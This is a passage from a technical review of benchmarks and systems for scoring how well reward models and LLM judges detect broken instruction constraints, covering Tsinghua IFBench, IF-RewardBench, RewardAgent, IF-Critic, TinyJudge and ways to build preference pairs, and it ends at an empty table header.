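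Annotators also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style, format or writing quality for reasons unrelated to the constraints, or in which the rejected response was better in these respects. They would probably have removed the pair with the plain 115-word answer and the richer 140-word one. But to rank such pairs correctly, a reward model has to give more weight to a broken constraint than to better writing, as it often must in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues similarly narrowed their test by checking that following the constraint hadn't made the response worse. A reward model could therefore do well on either benchmark and still choose the 140-word answer.

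Both groups have a good reason for leaving these pairs out, since people may disagree about which response is better. Someone who doesn't strictly need the limit might be happy with 20 extra words for a clearer explanation. But a policy model will still produce such responses during training, and they have to be ranked somehow. Always preferring the compliant response is also risky. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that rewards for simple, checkable constraints may push models away from the main task.

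Peng and colleagues don't report removing pairs for severity or writing quality. Severity can't reverse a preference in Tsinghua IFBench because the chosen response violates no constraints, but writing quality can, so the rejected response may be better written in some of the 444 pairs. When a reward model gets such a pair wrong, it may have missed the violation or given it too little weight.

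## How well reward models and judges pick the compliant response

When the rejected response broke only one constraint, most reward models preferred the compliant response little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Peng and colleagues reported this in February 2025 with the first results on Tsinghua IFBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. The first four models are trained reward models, and the last three are judge models.

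| Model | Simple (3 or more broken) | Normal (2 broken) | Hard (1 broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| o3-mini | 81.9 | 76.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 64.0 |

Some of these scores are too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3 points for the 264 pairs of the hard subset and about 6 points for a score near 80% on the 47 pairs of the simple subset. A score on the hard subset therefore has to reach roughly 56%, two standard errors above chance, to make guessing unlikely. GPT-4o and INF-ORM score below that threshold, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma is at it. The other four are clearly above it, though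 even o3-mini chose the wrong response in more than a third of the pairs.

A reward model with accuracy near 50% may still penalize each violation slightly, as in the earlier invented example, and ArmoRM's results fit this explanation. Suppose other factors create normally distributed differences in reward between the responses, and each broken constraint lowers a response's reward by about a quarter of the standard deviation of those differences. The expected accuracy would be 60% with one broken constraint, 68% with two and 76% with three. ArmoRM's accuracies are all within sampling error of these figures.

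Llama 3 8B, prompted as a judge model, scored about 13% on every subset, probably because of a technical failure. Taken literally, the score would mean that the model strongly preferred responses that violated the constraints. Peng and colleagues don't explain it, but the same model got 2.6% on a test of factual knowledge, so it probably gave answers in a form the scoring code couldn't use.

### Newer scores on the same pairs

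In March 2026, Wen and colleagues published results for newer models on all 444 pairs. Gemini-3-Flash scored 80.2%, GPT-5-mini 75.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 67.8%. The trained reward models scored lower, and the best were InternLM2-20B-Reward at 63.1% and Skywork-Reward-V2 at 62.8%.

Comparing these results with the earlier ones requires weighting the three subset scores by subset size. On that basis, GPT-4o had scored 61%, o3-mini 70%, ArmoRM 63% and the older Skywork-Reward-Llama model 65%. General language models therefore improved greatly within about a year, while trained reward models did not measurably improve. Part of the judge models' gain may come from the prompt, because Wen and colleagues told them to put instruction following first. Trained reward models receive no such prompt, and InternLM2-20B-Reward scored almost the same in both groups' tests (63.3% and 63.1%).

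Wen and colleagues don't give separate scores for the hard subset, but Gemini-3-Flash's minimum score can be calculated from its total. It ranked about 356 pairs correctly, and only 180 pairs were simple or normal, so it must have ranked at least about 176 of the 264 hard pairs correctly, or 67%. That minimum is slightly above the 64.6% that o3-mini scored in early 2025. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judge models may do better.

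### Easier tests of the same skill

Trained reward models do better on some other benchmarks, such as the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues write in their introduction that leading models score below 40% on this part, but their table lists 66.3% for Skywork-Reward-V2 and 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Bradley-Terry model can convert accuracy on sets of four responses into an approximate accuracy on pairs. If the compliant response has s times the strength of each rejected one, it wins against three of them with probability s/(s + 3) and against one with probability s/(s + 1). In tests by Wen and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the compliant response from sets of four 64.4% of the time, which gives an s of about 5.4 and a pair accuracy of about 84%.

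| Model | RewardBench 2 (one of four) | Equivalent on pairs | Tsinghua IFBench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.4 | 92 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.3 | 88 | 75.7 | 85.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 64.4 | 84 | 62.8 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.8 | 66 | 59.9 | 81.5 |

LLMBar is a 2024 benchmark of human-labelled response pairs. In the adversarial part, which Wen and colleagues used, many rejected responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Skywork-Reward-V2 does about as well there as Gemini-3-Flash but scores 17 points lower than it on Tsinghua IFBench. Skywork-Reward-V2 would probably notice an answer about air conditioners when the user asked about heat pumps, but it often fails to notice when an answer on the right subject breaks a condition.

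The gap between its 84% and 62.8% is what one would expect if woven constraints are harder to detect than appended ones, but it isn't proof, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. RewardBench 2 has only constraints that a program can check, while Tsinghua IFBench also has soft ones, some of which may be mislabeled.

### Ranking several responses

IF-RewardBench tests whether a judge can put several responses in the right order. The measure is Kendall's tau:

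tau = (preferences ranked correctly − preferences ranked wrongly) / all preferences

A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

Among the four heat-pump answers compared earlier, A is preferred to B, C and D, and B and C are each preferred to D, which gives five preferences. A judge that ranks the answers A, B, D, C gets four of these right and reverses the one between C and D, so tau is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The order of B and C doesn't affect tau, because neither dominates the other.

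Wen and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which also handles ties. A tie lowers tau-b less than a reversal does. If the judge gave A and B the same score and got the other four preferences right, tau-b would be 4/√(5 × 4), or about 0.89.

The researchers tested the general language models both with and without a checklist. Without one, the models compared the responses two at a time, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into a ranking using Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

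| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | not applicable | 0.133 |

Ignoring ties, people ranked about 88% of the preferences correctly, Gemini-3-Pro about 80% and Skywork-Reward-V2 about 57%. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored highest of the eight dedicated reward models, all of which scored below 0.2. The three that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict scored 0.072 or lower.

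The 0.133 and the 0.755 are not directly comparable, because people had a checklist and the reward models did not. The fair comparison is with general models that also had no checklist. The stronger of these, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, are still far ahead of the reward models, but Qwen-3-32B does no better than Skywork-Reward-V2, which is built on a model a quarter the size of Qwen's.

All the general models scored higher overall with the checklist. Wen and colleagues suggest that without it, the models have trouble finding the constraints in a complex instruction. The results for different types of instruction support this only in part. On single-turn requests, Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better without the checklist (0.589) than with it (0.561), and so did DeepSeek-V3.2. On multi-turn conversations, the checklist raised Gemini-3-Flash from 0.460 to 0.599 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.257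 to 0.412. For these two models, the checklist helped most where a constraint could come from an earlier message. Ranking seven responses also takes 21 comparisons but only seven gradings, and this difference in effort may explain why leaving out the checklist made so little difference on single-turn requests.

General criteria can also help a judge model, even when they aren't written for the particular instruction. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, used a language model to derive grading criteria from 70 preference pairs. Adding the criteria to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points. That score averages all six of the benchmark's skills, so the gain on instruction following could be larger or smaller.

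### Missed violations

With a checklist, a judge can make two kinds of error. It can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm about a constraint that the response met. The F1 score on violations combines both:

- precision P is the share of reported violations that are real
- recall R is the share of real violations that the judge reports
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Responses in IF-RewardBench follow about 75% of the constraints, so a judge that passed everything would be right on about 75% of the verdicts, but its F1 on violations would be 0. Wen and colleagues report F1 separately for violated and followed constraints.

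Together, the two F1 scores show roughly whether missed violations or false alarms are more common. If 25 of 100 verdicts should be violations, only one combination of caught violations and false alarms produces a given pair of scores. The last two columns of the table are estimates because Wen and colleagues average F1 over instructions instead of pooling the verdicts.

| Judge | F1 on violations | F1 on followed constraints | Violations caught (of 25) | False alarms (of 75) |
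|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.923 | 17 | 4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.909 | 15 | 4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.880 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.840 | 4 | 6 |

These judges raise similar numbers of false alarms but differ greatly in how many violations they catch, which supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion that missed violations are the main bottleneck. The small Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. By the same estimate, it raises about 20 false alarms and catches only 8 violations.

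When two responses differ on only one constraint, a judge that misses the violation has no other basis for preferring one. If it fails to notice that B is too long, for example, B passes all four checks and ties with A.

The human scores are also well below 1. One group of annotators produced the labels and another produced the baseline, so 0.744 reflects how much two careful groups agree about violations. Gemini-3-Pro's score is closer to the human baseline than the baseline is to 1. Some of its remaining errors are probably cases where people would also disagree.

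More computation helps some judges. With reasoning switched off, GLM-4.6's tau with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284. A majority vote over several sets of verdicts raised it to 0.484, but the gain stopped at five votes. Voting barely helped Qwen-3-32B, whose tau never rose above 0.298. Voting can correct errors that occur in only some runs, but not violations that the judge misses nearly every time.

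### The hardest constraints

Wen and colleagues compare types of constraint using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels. The coefficient allows a fair comparison between types that responses usually follow and types they often break.

Judges were generally best on numerical and format constraints, such as C1 and C3. Their inconsistent word counts probably did little harm, because many responses are far from the limit. Judges were worst, and furthest behind people, on style constraints and on "situation" constraints, which ask for a persona or an answer suited to a given setting. C4 would probably fall into one of these categories, so judges are probably least reliable on the one constraint that a program can't check. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may not suit such constraints and that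 graded scores might work better.

Judges also did worse on instructions that involve chained tasks or a choice between branches, on those with more constraints, and on conversations of four or more turns. Responses from stronger models were also harder to rank, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the higher quality of those responses and the smaller differences between them. If so, a judge that works well for the current policy model may work less well for a better one.

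### Conflicts with the system prompt

Most judges did worse than random guessing on the 50 instructions taken from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often make contradictory requests. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points marked with asterisks, and the user asks for exactly five marked with dashes. IF-RewardBench treats the system prompt as binding, so the response with three bullet points is the better one.

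Without a checklist, 14 of the 16 judges tested had a negative tau on this group. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, so it reversed more than three-quarters of the preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored −0.489. The other two judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, scored 0.211 and 0.161.

A judge can notice every constraint and still get these cases wrong. In one case, GLM-4.6 correctly described which response followed the system prompt and which followed the user. It then chose the one that followed the user, reasoning that the user's request was newer and more specific. Many people who didn't know that system prompts take priority would agree. A developer who wants a judge to apply that rule should probably state it in the judge's prompt.

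These 50 instructions also distort a broader result. Wen and colleagues report that, without a checklist, judges do much worse on instructions with system prompts than on single-turn requests. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 0.189 on the first and 0.359 on the second. But the 50 conflicts make up a fifth of the 247 instructions with system prompts. If the reported scores are simple averages over instructions, removing the conflicts would raise GLM-4.6 to about 0.38 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.208 to about 0.38, close to their single-turn scores. Skywork-Reward-V2 would rise from 0.039 to about 0.17. Most of the apparent difficulty of system prompts therefore comes from deciding which instruction takes priority.

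### Whether benchmark scores predict best-of-n results

Developers use these benchmarks to choose a reward model or judge, so the scores should predict how well it works in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models. A small policy model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. The average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with the average quality of the picks (0.87, where 1 is perfect). The correlation was weaker for IFEval, the only one of the seven benchmarks that tests constraints.

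The same scores were poor predictors of how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy model against each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores gave worse results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policy models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they were built on a different base model from the policy model.

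To test judges specifically on constraints, Wen and colleagues took 300 new instructions from an online chat service and sampled eight responses to each. Annotators graded every response against a checklist. Fifteen judges then picked the best response to each instruction. A judge's score is the average share of constraints its picks met.

The published scores support the claim that IF-RewardBench predicts these results better than older benchmarks. For judges working without a checklist, Kendall's tau between benchmark score and best-of-8 result, calculated from those scores, is 0.83 for IF-RewardBench, 0.63 for LLMBar, 0.61 for the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 and 0.58 for Tsinghua IFBench. The exact size of the lead is uncertain because the comparison covers only 15 judges.

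IF-RewardBench also had an advantage in predicting the best-of-8 results because it closely resembled that test. Both used the same 16 policy models and annotation procedure, and some of the benchmark's instructions came from a similar chat service. Its lead might be smaller for a developer with a different policy model and different users.

The judges differed little in practice. The best, GPT-5-mini, picked responses that met 85.7% of their constraints, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, picked responses that met 79.6%. On a request with five constraints, that is a difference of about 0.3 constraints per answer. Wen and colleagues don't report a score for random picking, but it was probably close to 80%, because Llama-3.1-8B had a tau of 0.000 on IF-RewardBench without a checklist. Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 81.7%, so using it for best-of-8 sampling may have gained only about two points. They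 also don't report a score for a perfect judge, so it's unclear how much better a judge could have done.

The checklist improved every general model's score on IF-RewardBench, but eight of the 12 general models chose better responses without it. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 85.7% without the checklist and 83.8% with it. Ties are a plausible reason. If a judge passes several of the eight responses on every constraint, they all share the top score, and Wen and colleagues use their average quality as the result. Some of the tied responses may contain violations that the judge missed, and the checklist score gives no way to choose among them, whereas direct comparison usually still produces a winner.

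## Reward systems that add constraint checks to a preference score

Grading against a checklist often gives several responses the same score, and a preference score often favours a response that breaks a constraint. Adding the two scores might fix both problems. Peng and colleagues built such a system, RewardAgent, and tested it on Tsinghua IFBench, which they introduced in the same paper.

### How RewardAgent scores a response

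The total reward for a response y to an instruction x is:

r(x, y) = λ × r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i × a_i(x, y)

Here r_RM is the score from the reward model ArmoRM. Each a_i is the score from a "verification agent", a language model with tools that checks one aspect of correctness. RewardAgent has two, one for facts and one for hard constraints. The weights λ and w_i are all 1.

The system works in five steps:

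1. A router, which is a prompted language model, reads the instruction and selects the agents it needs.
2. A parser lists the hard constraints in the instruction.
3. For each constraint, a language model writes a Python function that takes the response and returns true or false.
4. The system runs each function. If Python reports an error, the model receives the error message and the faulty code, and writes a new version.
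5. The system averages the verdicts and adds the average to the other scores.

GPT-4o mini performs all the language-model steps in the main version. A cheaper version uses Llama 3 8B, with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B for the constraints.

Step 4 repairs only code that fails to run. A function that looks for "-", "*" and "•" would run without errors but wrongly pass the earlier heat-pump answer that used arrows as bullets.

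The factuality agent compares two responses, picks out their main contradiction, gathers evidence about it and scores both responses. Peng and colleagues describe this score as running from 0 to 1, but their prompt specifies a scale of 1 to 10, and they don't explain the conversion. Because the weights are 1, adding the raw numbers would make a one-point difference in factuality count as much as breaking every hard constraint.

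### When a preference outvotes a broken constraint

Of the two earlier answers about the heat pump, the 115-word one meets all four constraints, while the richer 140-word one breaks C1. The parser should list C1, C2 and C3, so the constraint scores are 1.00 and 0.67. Assuming both answers get the same factuality score, that score cancels out.

In the earlier invented example, the reward model scored the longer answer 0.8 higher. The table shows the totals for that gap and for a reward model that ranks responses identically but gives scores one-tenth the size.

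| Preference scores (115 words, 140 words) | Total for 115 words | Total for 140 words | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 2.80 | 3.00 | 3.47 | 140 words |
| 0.20, 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 115 words |

Dividing every preference score by ten changes none of the reward model's own rankings, but it reverses the combined one. In general, if the instruction has n hard constraints and one response breaks a single one of them, the preference score outvotes the check when:

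λ × (difference in r_RM) > w / n

With three constraints and weights of 1, the threshold is 0.33. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.33 corresponds to a preference of only 58% to 42%, so even a mild preference for the longer answer would outweigh the word limit. With five constraints, the threshold falls to 0.20, so each constraint becomes easier to outweigh as the user adds more.

Peng and colleagues don't report the range of ArmoRM's scores or test other weights, though they suggest the weights could vary with the instruction. A developer who wants constraints to take priority could avoid the problem by ranking responses on the checks first and using the preference score only to break ties. But a faulty checker would then override the preference score every time.

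### Results on Tsinghua IFBench

The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. In the hard subset, the rejected response breaks only one constraint.

| System | Simple | Normal | Hard | All 444 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 70.2 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 56.1 |
| ArmoRM alone | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| RewardAgent (Llama and Qwen) | 70.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| RewardAgent (GPT-4o mini) | 78.7 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 75.5 |

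The main version ranked 56 more pairs correctly than ArmoRM alone, 49 of them in the hard subset. The checks must therefore have overridden ArmoRM fairly often, which suggests its scores for the two responses in a pair were usually close. The cheaper version gained much less, so the result depends on how well the models parse constraints and write code.

To find out where the gain came from, Peng and colleagues replaced the constraint agent with a single GPT-4o mini score for the whole response. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 60.4%, which is no better than ArmoRM alone. The score therefore added nothing useful, although the same model could write useful code. This comparison removes both the list of constraints and the code, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Having GPT-4o mini judge each listed constraint without code would separate their effects.

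The router wasn't a major source of error. When the researchers skipped it and always ran only the constraint agent, accuracy rose to 77.5%, or about nine more pairs ranked correctly. The system still ranked about 100 pairs wrongly.

Scores on the smaller subsets are less reliable. When the factuality agent searched Google instead of relying on the model's own knowledge, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 80.5% on the normal subset and fell from 78.7% to 68.1% on the simple subset. Neither change has an obvious connection to constraints, and overall accuracy barely changed.

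In February 2025, RewardAgent was well ahead of every individual model. By March 2026, Gemini-3-Flash had overtaken it, scoring 80.2% in tests by Wen and colleagues without running any code.

### Constraints the parser leaves out

Tsinghua IFBench embeds its constraints in the prose, and some of them are soft, but RewardAgent checks only hard constraints. RewardAgent also prompts its parser model not to "infer or output constraints that are implicitly included in the instruction", giving general style and unstated rules as examples.

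This conflict is partly a matter of wording. A woven constraint is stated in the instruction, so the parser can extract it without inferring anything. The merged heat-pump instruction ends "Include the word 'refrigerator' and stay within 120 words", so the parser should still be able to extract C1 and C2.

The main gap is in checking soft constraints. The parser would probably leave out C4, the condition that the answer suit a ten-year-old. If it did list C4, a model would have to write a Python test for it, perhaps one that measures sentence length. When the rejected response breaks only C4, both responses pass every hard check, and ArmoRM and the factuality agent determine which one scores higher.

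A rough calculation shows that 78.0% is still possible. If the checks are always right when they favour one response, and the system otherwise does as well as ArmoRM alone, at 59.5%, the checks would need to decide about 46% of the hard pairs. That share would have to be higher if the checks were sometimes wrong.

The gain is therefore good evidence that generated code catches violations of hard constraints that a preference model misses, but not that RewardAgent can judge tone or audience. Peng and colleagues plot how often the rejected responses break each category of constraint, but they don't report accuracy by category. They also didn't test a version of the instructions with the constraints listed separately, so the effect of including them in the prose is unknown.

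### Best-of-32 selection

Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to choose among 32 responses per instruction, with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o as policy models. They tested it on IFEval and on CELLO, a 2024 benchmark of complex instructions. RewardAgent's choices scored higher than ArmoRM's on both benchmarks, and higher still when RewardAgent always ran only the constraint agent. The paper plots these gains but doesn't state their size in the text.

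Results with GPT-4o improved even though GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, did the checking. Writing a program to count words is easier than writing a good answer within a word limit, so a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the policy model.

IFEval is a favourable test for RewardAgent, though, because both use programs to check the same constraints. A higher score shows that RewardAgent's generated programs often agree with IFEval's, but it doesn't measure other aspects of the chosen answers' quality.

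### Grading the whole checklist in one pass

In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that covers both hard and soft constraints. A checklist generator first splits the instruction into constraints. Given the checklist and a response, the judge then generates an explanation and a verdict of 0 or 1 for every item in a single output. The reward is the mean verdict. It includes no preference score that could offset a violation, but it can't rank responses with equal means.

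The researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to write checklists by copying each constraint word for word from the instruction and leaving out background, then trained the generator on those checklists. This works for constraints woven into the instruction, such as "so a ten-year-old could follow it", because copying the phrase avoids paraphrase errors. The checklist will omit unstated constraints, because there are no words to copy. Human reviewers judged 97.5% of the generator's checklists correct on 1,000 test samples, but they presumably used the same definition of a constraint, which excludes unstated ones.

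DeepSeek-R1 also wrote five critiques of each of 110,000 responses. Two other language models checked the critiques for errors, and a majority vote settled each verdict. For length limits, a script counted the relevant text, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique to match, under instructions to present the count as its own. IF-Critic therefore learned from explanations with exact counts, although it has no script when it grades a new response. Leaving out the script-based revision lowered the average F1 score by about 0.05, more than leaving out any other filtering step.

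In a final stage, Wen and colleagues trained IF-Critic on preference pairs of critiques. To make each pair, they took a critique with at least one wrong verdict and replaced only the wrong parts. The chosen and rejected critiques therefore differ only on the constraints that were misjudged, which avoids the irrelevant differences that complicate pairs of ordinary responses.

The next table shows each judge's F1 score for detecting violations when it grades the whole checklist at once. The Multi-IF labels came from programs, and all other labels came from people.

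| Judge | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Critic | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.892 |
| o4-mini | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.570 | 0.793 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.278 | 0.424 | 0.330 | 0.548 |

Wen and colleagues report that IF-Critic beats Gemini-3-Pro by 0.866 to 0.857 on average F1, which also counts the constraints that responses followed. This small lead depends on EvalCritic, a test set that the researchers built from their own instructions with their own checklist generator. On the other three test sets, Gemini-3-Pro averages 0.871 when it grades constraints separately, and IF-Critic averages 0.865. IF-Critic has only 14 billion parameters, so matching a leading general model is still a strong result.

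A second comparison probably overstates IF-Critic's accuracy. Wen and colleagues paired responses that met every constraint with responses that didn't, then removed every pair that IF-Critic had scored as a tie. In the remaining pairs, IF-Critic picked the compliant response 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the set, compared with 57% to 71% for Skywork-Reward-V2. But a judge that misses the only violation usually scores the pair as a tie, so removing ties can hide these errors. For example, a judge that ranks 60% of pairs correctly, reverses 3% and ties on 37% would have a reported accuracy of 95% after the ties were removed. Wen and colleagues don't report how many pairs they removed.

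#### One pass or separate calls

It is unclear whether judges are less accurate when they grade all constraints in a single pass. In the study by Pan and colleagues described earlier, separate calls worked better. Wen and colleagues found the same for general models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, but o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did slightly better when given the whole checklist at once. A version of IF-Critic trained to grade one constraint at a time also did worse than the original.

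*TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for QwQ-32B. On soft constraints, QwQ-32B's precision against human labels rose from 78.2% in one pass to 83.9% with separate judgments. The test used only 100 soft-constraint cases, so this difference could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B improved more, from 74.5% to 83.5%.

In the LIFT system, Goldstein and colleagues call their judge once per soft constraint and give it only the part of the response that the constraint covers. When the judge checks the tone of one section, the rest of the document can't affect the result, but the system has to identify where each section begins and ends.

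The main argument for a single pass is speed. Wen and colleagues used different judges to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same instruction. A training step took about three times as long with QwQ-32B as with IF-Critic. The trained model also met every constraint on more CFBench instructions with IF-Critic (59%, up from 46% before training) than with QwQ-32B (54%) or Skywork-Reward-V2 (50%). GPT-4o graded these responses, so the figures include its errors.

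### Small judges for soft constraints

TinyJudge uses even less compute by giving each type of soft constraint its own small model. Zeng and colleagues use three 0.6-billion-parameter judges, one each for style, meaning and structure, while programs check the hard constraints. To train the judges, they had Gemini 3 Pro add a soft constraint to each request, sampled responses from several models, and then had Gemini label whether each response complied.

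The reward is the sum of two averages:

R = (mean verdict on hard constraints) + (mean verdict on soft constraints)

If the style judge covers C4, a fully compliant answer about the heat pump gets 2.00. Breaking only C1 lowers the score to 1.67, and breaking only C4 lowers it to 1.00. C4 counts three times as much as C1 because it is the only soft constraint. RewardAgent has the opposite bias, since breaking C4 doesn't change its constraint score.

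Zeng and colleagues chose the three categories through an experiment in which they divided soft constraints into seven categories and trained a separate policy model on each. The models trained on style, structure or meaning met every constraint on 49% to 50% of CFBench instructions, and the other models did so on 45% to 47%. CFBench has 1,000 instructions, so some of these differences are within sampling error. The researchers also used CFBench in their final tests, so their results on it may be slightly too favourable.

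Zeng and colleagues report that TinyJudge improves the precision of the reward by 12%, based on a comparison between a version with 4-billion-parameter judges (91.3%) and Qwen3-32B (79.5%). The 0.6-billion-parameter judges reached 85.2%. Gemini 3 Pro produced both the reference labels and the labels in the training data, so the test measures how well the small judges reproduce Gemini's labels. The researchers had human labels for 200 other cases, but they report using them to test only the large judges.

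The time savings are clearer. Scoring a response took 360 milliseconds with Qwen3-32B, 69 with the smallest judges and 32 with programs alone. Total training time fell from 23.4 hours with Qwen3-32B to 8.1 hours.

Policy models trained with TinyJudge also did better. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6% over five benchmarks before training, 57.3% after training with Qwen3-32B as the judge of soft constraints, and 61.5% after training with TinyJudge. Oddly, TinyJudge's biggest advantage over the large judges was on Multi-IF, which tests only hard constraints. On FollowBench, which includes soft ones, training with TinyJudge beat training with the best large judge by only one point. More accurate soft rewards may interfere less with learning the hard constraints, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

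Each new type of constraint needs another trained judge, and every judge learns to repeat the errors of its teacher model. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) takes labels from the instructions instead, without a teacher model. It samples one response to a request that includes a constraint and another to the same request without it, then labels the first as compliant and the second as not. For C4, an answer written for a ten-year-old would be the positive example and an ordinary explanation the negative one. These labels take very little effort to produce, but some will be wrong, because a model may ignore the constraint when the request includes it or satisfy it by chance when the request doesn't.

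## Building preference pairs for training

A poor choice of rejected response does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because a model learns from every consistent difference between the preferred and rejected responses, including those unrelated to the constraint. For example, if the rejected response is always longer, the model can learn to favour short answers without learning to follow length limits.

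### Four ways to get a rejected response

The table shows one pair for each of four methods. The instruction in every pair is the full heat-pump request with C1 to C4.

| Method | What the researcher does | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | scores eight answers and keeps the best and the worst | 115 words, meets C1 to C4 | 190 words in bullets, full of engineering terms |
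| Deletion | removes C2 from the request and has a model answer the rest | "A heat pump works like a refrigerator in reverse..." | "A heat pump works like a sponge that soaks up heat..." |
| Alteration | changes C1 to "at least 200 words" and has a model answer that | 115 words | 220 words |
| Editing | rewrites only the words that break C4 | "...gives off its heat through warm metal pipes" | "...gives off its heat through a condenser" |

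Sampling teaches a model to avoid mistakes that occur in real responses. RewardAgent and UltraIF, a 2025 project, both build their pairs this way. According to Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, UltraIF trains a model to add constraints to instructions step by step, then samples responses and pairs those that pass an evaluation with those that fail. However, two sampled responses usually differ in many ways at once. In the example, the chosen answer is shorter, plainer and in prose, so a model that had learned only to prefer shorter answers would still rank the pair correctly. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses also tends to select ones that the scorer has misjudged, because an overrated response is more likely to come top.

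Deleting a constraint from an instruction isolates its effect. In MuSC, Li and colleagues split an instruction into single constraints and remove some at random. The response to the full instruction becomes the chosen one, and the response to the shortened instruction becomes the rejected one. But the rejected response may meet the deleted constraint anyway. For example, if the deleted constraint was to mention a refrigerator when explaining heat pumps, many explanations would do so unprompted. An answer that mentions a refrigerator is also acceptable under the shortened request, so it is never rejected for doing so. The model can therefore learn to mention refrigerators whenever heat pumps come up, whether or not the user asked.

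Alteration can close that shortcut. In IOPO, researchers change a constraint so that the new response contradicts the original one. The 220-word answer loses under "at most 120 words" but wins under "at least 200 words", so the same two responses can form a second pair with the preference reversed. Let d be the score of the 115-word answer minus the score of the 220-word one. If the model ignores the instruction, d is the same in both pairs, and their combined loss is:

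−log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d)

This loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, the same as guessing. A general preference for short answers would raise it. The loss can fall below 1.39 only if d depends on the instruction.

However, because the two answers are far apart in length, a model could learn to prefer short answers for a maximum and long ones for a minimum, and still accept 140 words when the limit is 120. Some constraints also have no obvious opposite.

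Altering the prompt could also work for unstated constraints. Changing "It's for my daughter's primary-school class" to "It's for my engineering class" reverses which of two answers suits the reader better, and a grader can point to the words that caused the reversal.

Editing keeps nearly everything else in the pair the same, so the pair shows which words caused the failure. BMC makes minimal changes to a failing response to produce the chosen one, and IF-Critic similarly edits critiques to make pairs. But the chosen response is always the edited one, so the model may learn to imitate the editor's wording. In the example, it might learn to avoid "condenser" without learning to write for a child. The risk is greater if a stronger model does the editing, as in From Complex to Simple, where a teacher model corrects a student model's answers. SPAR reduces it by having the model correct its own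 answers.

### DPO on RewardAgent's pairs

Peng and colleagues tested whether better scoring leads to better training pairs. They used DPO to train Zephyr-7B on pairs selected by either ArmoRM or the cheaper version of RewardAgent. They started with a version of Zephyr that had received only supervised fine-tuning, so earlier preference training could not affect the result.

The responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per instruction from various language models, and from Zephyr itself, which wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback instructions. In both sets, each preference pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to the same instruction.

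| Training pairs | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
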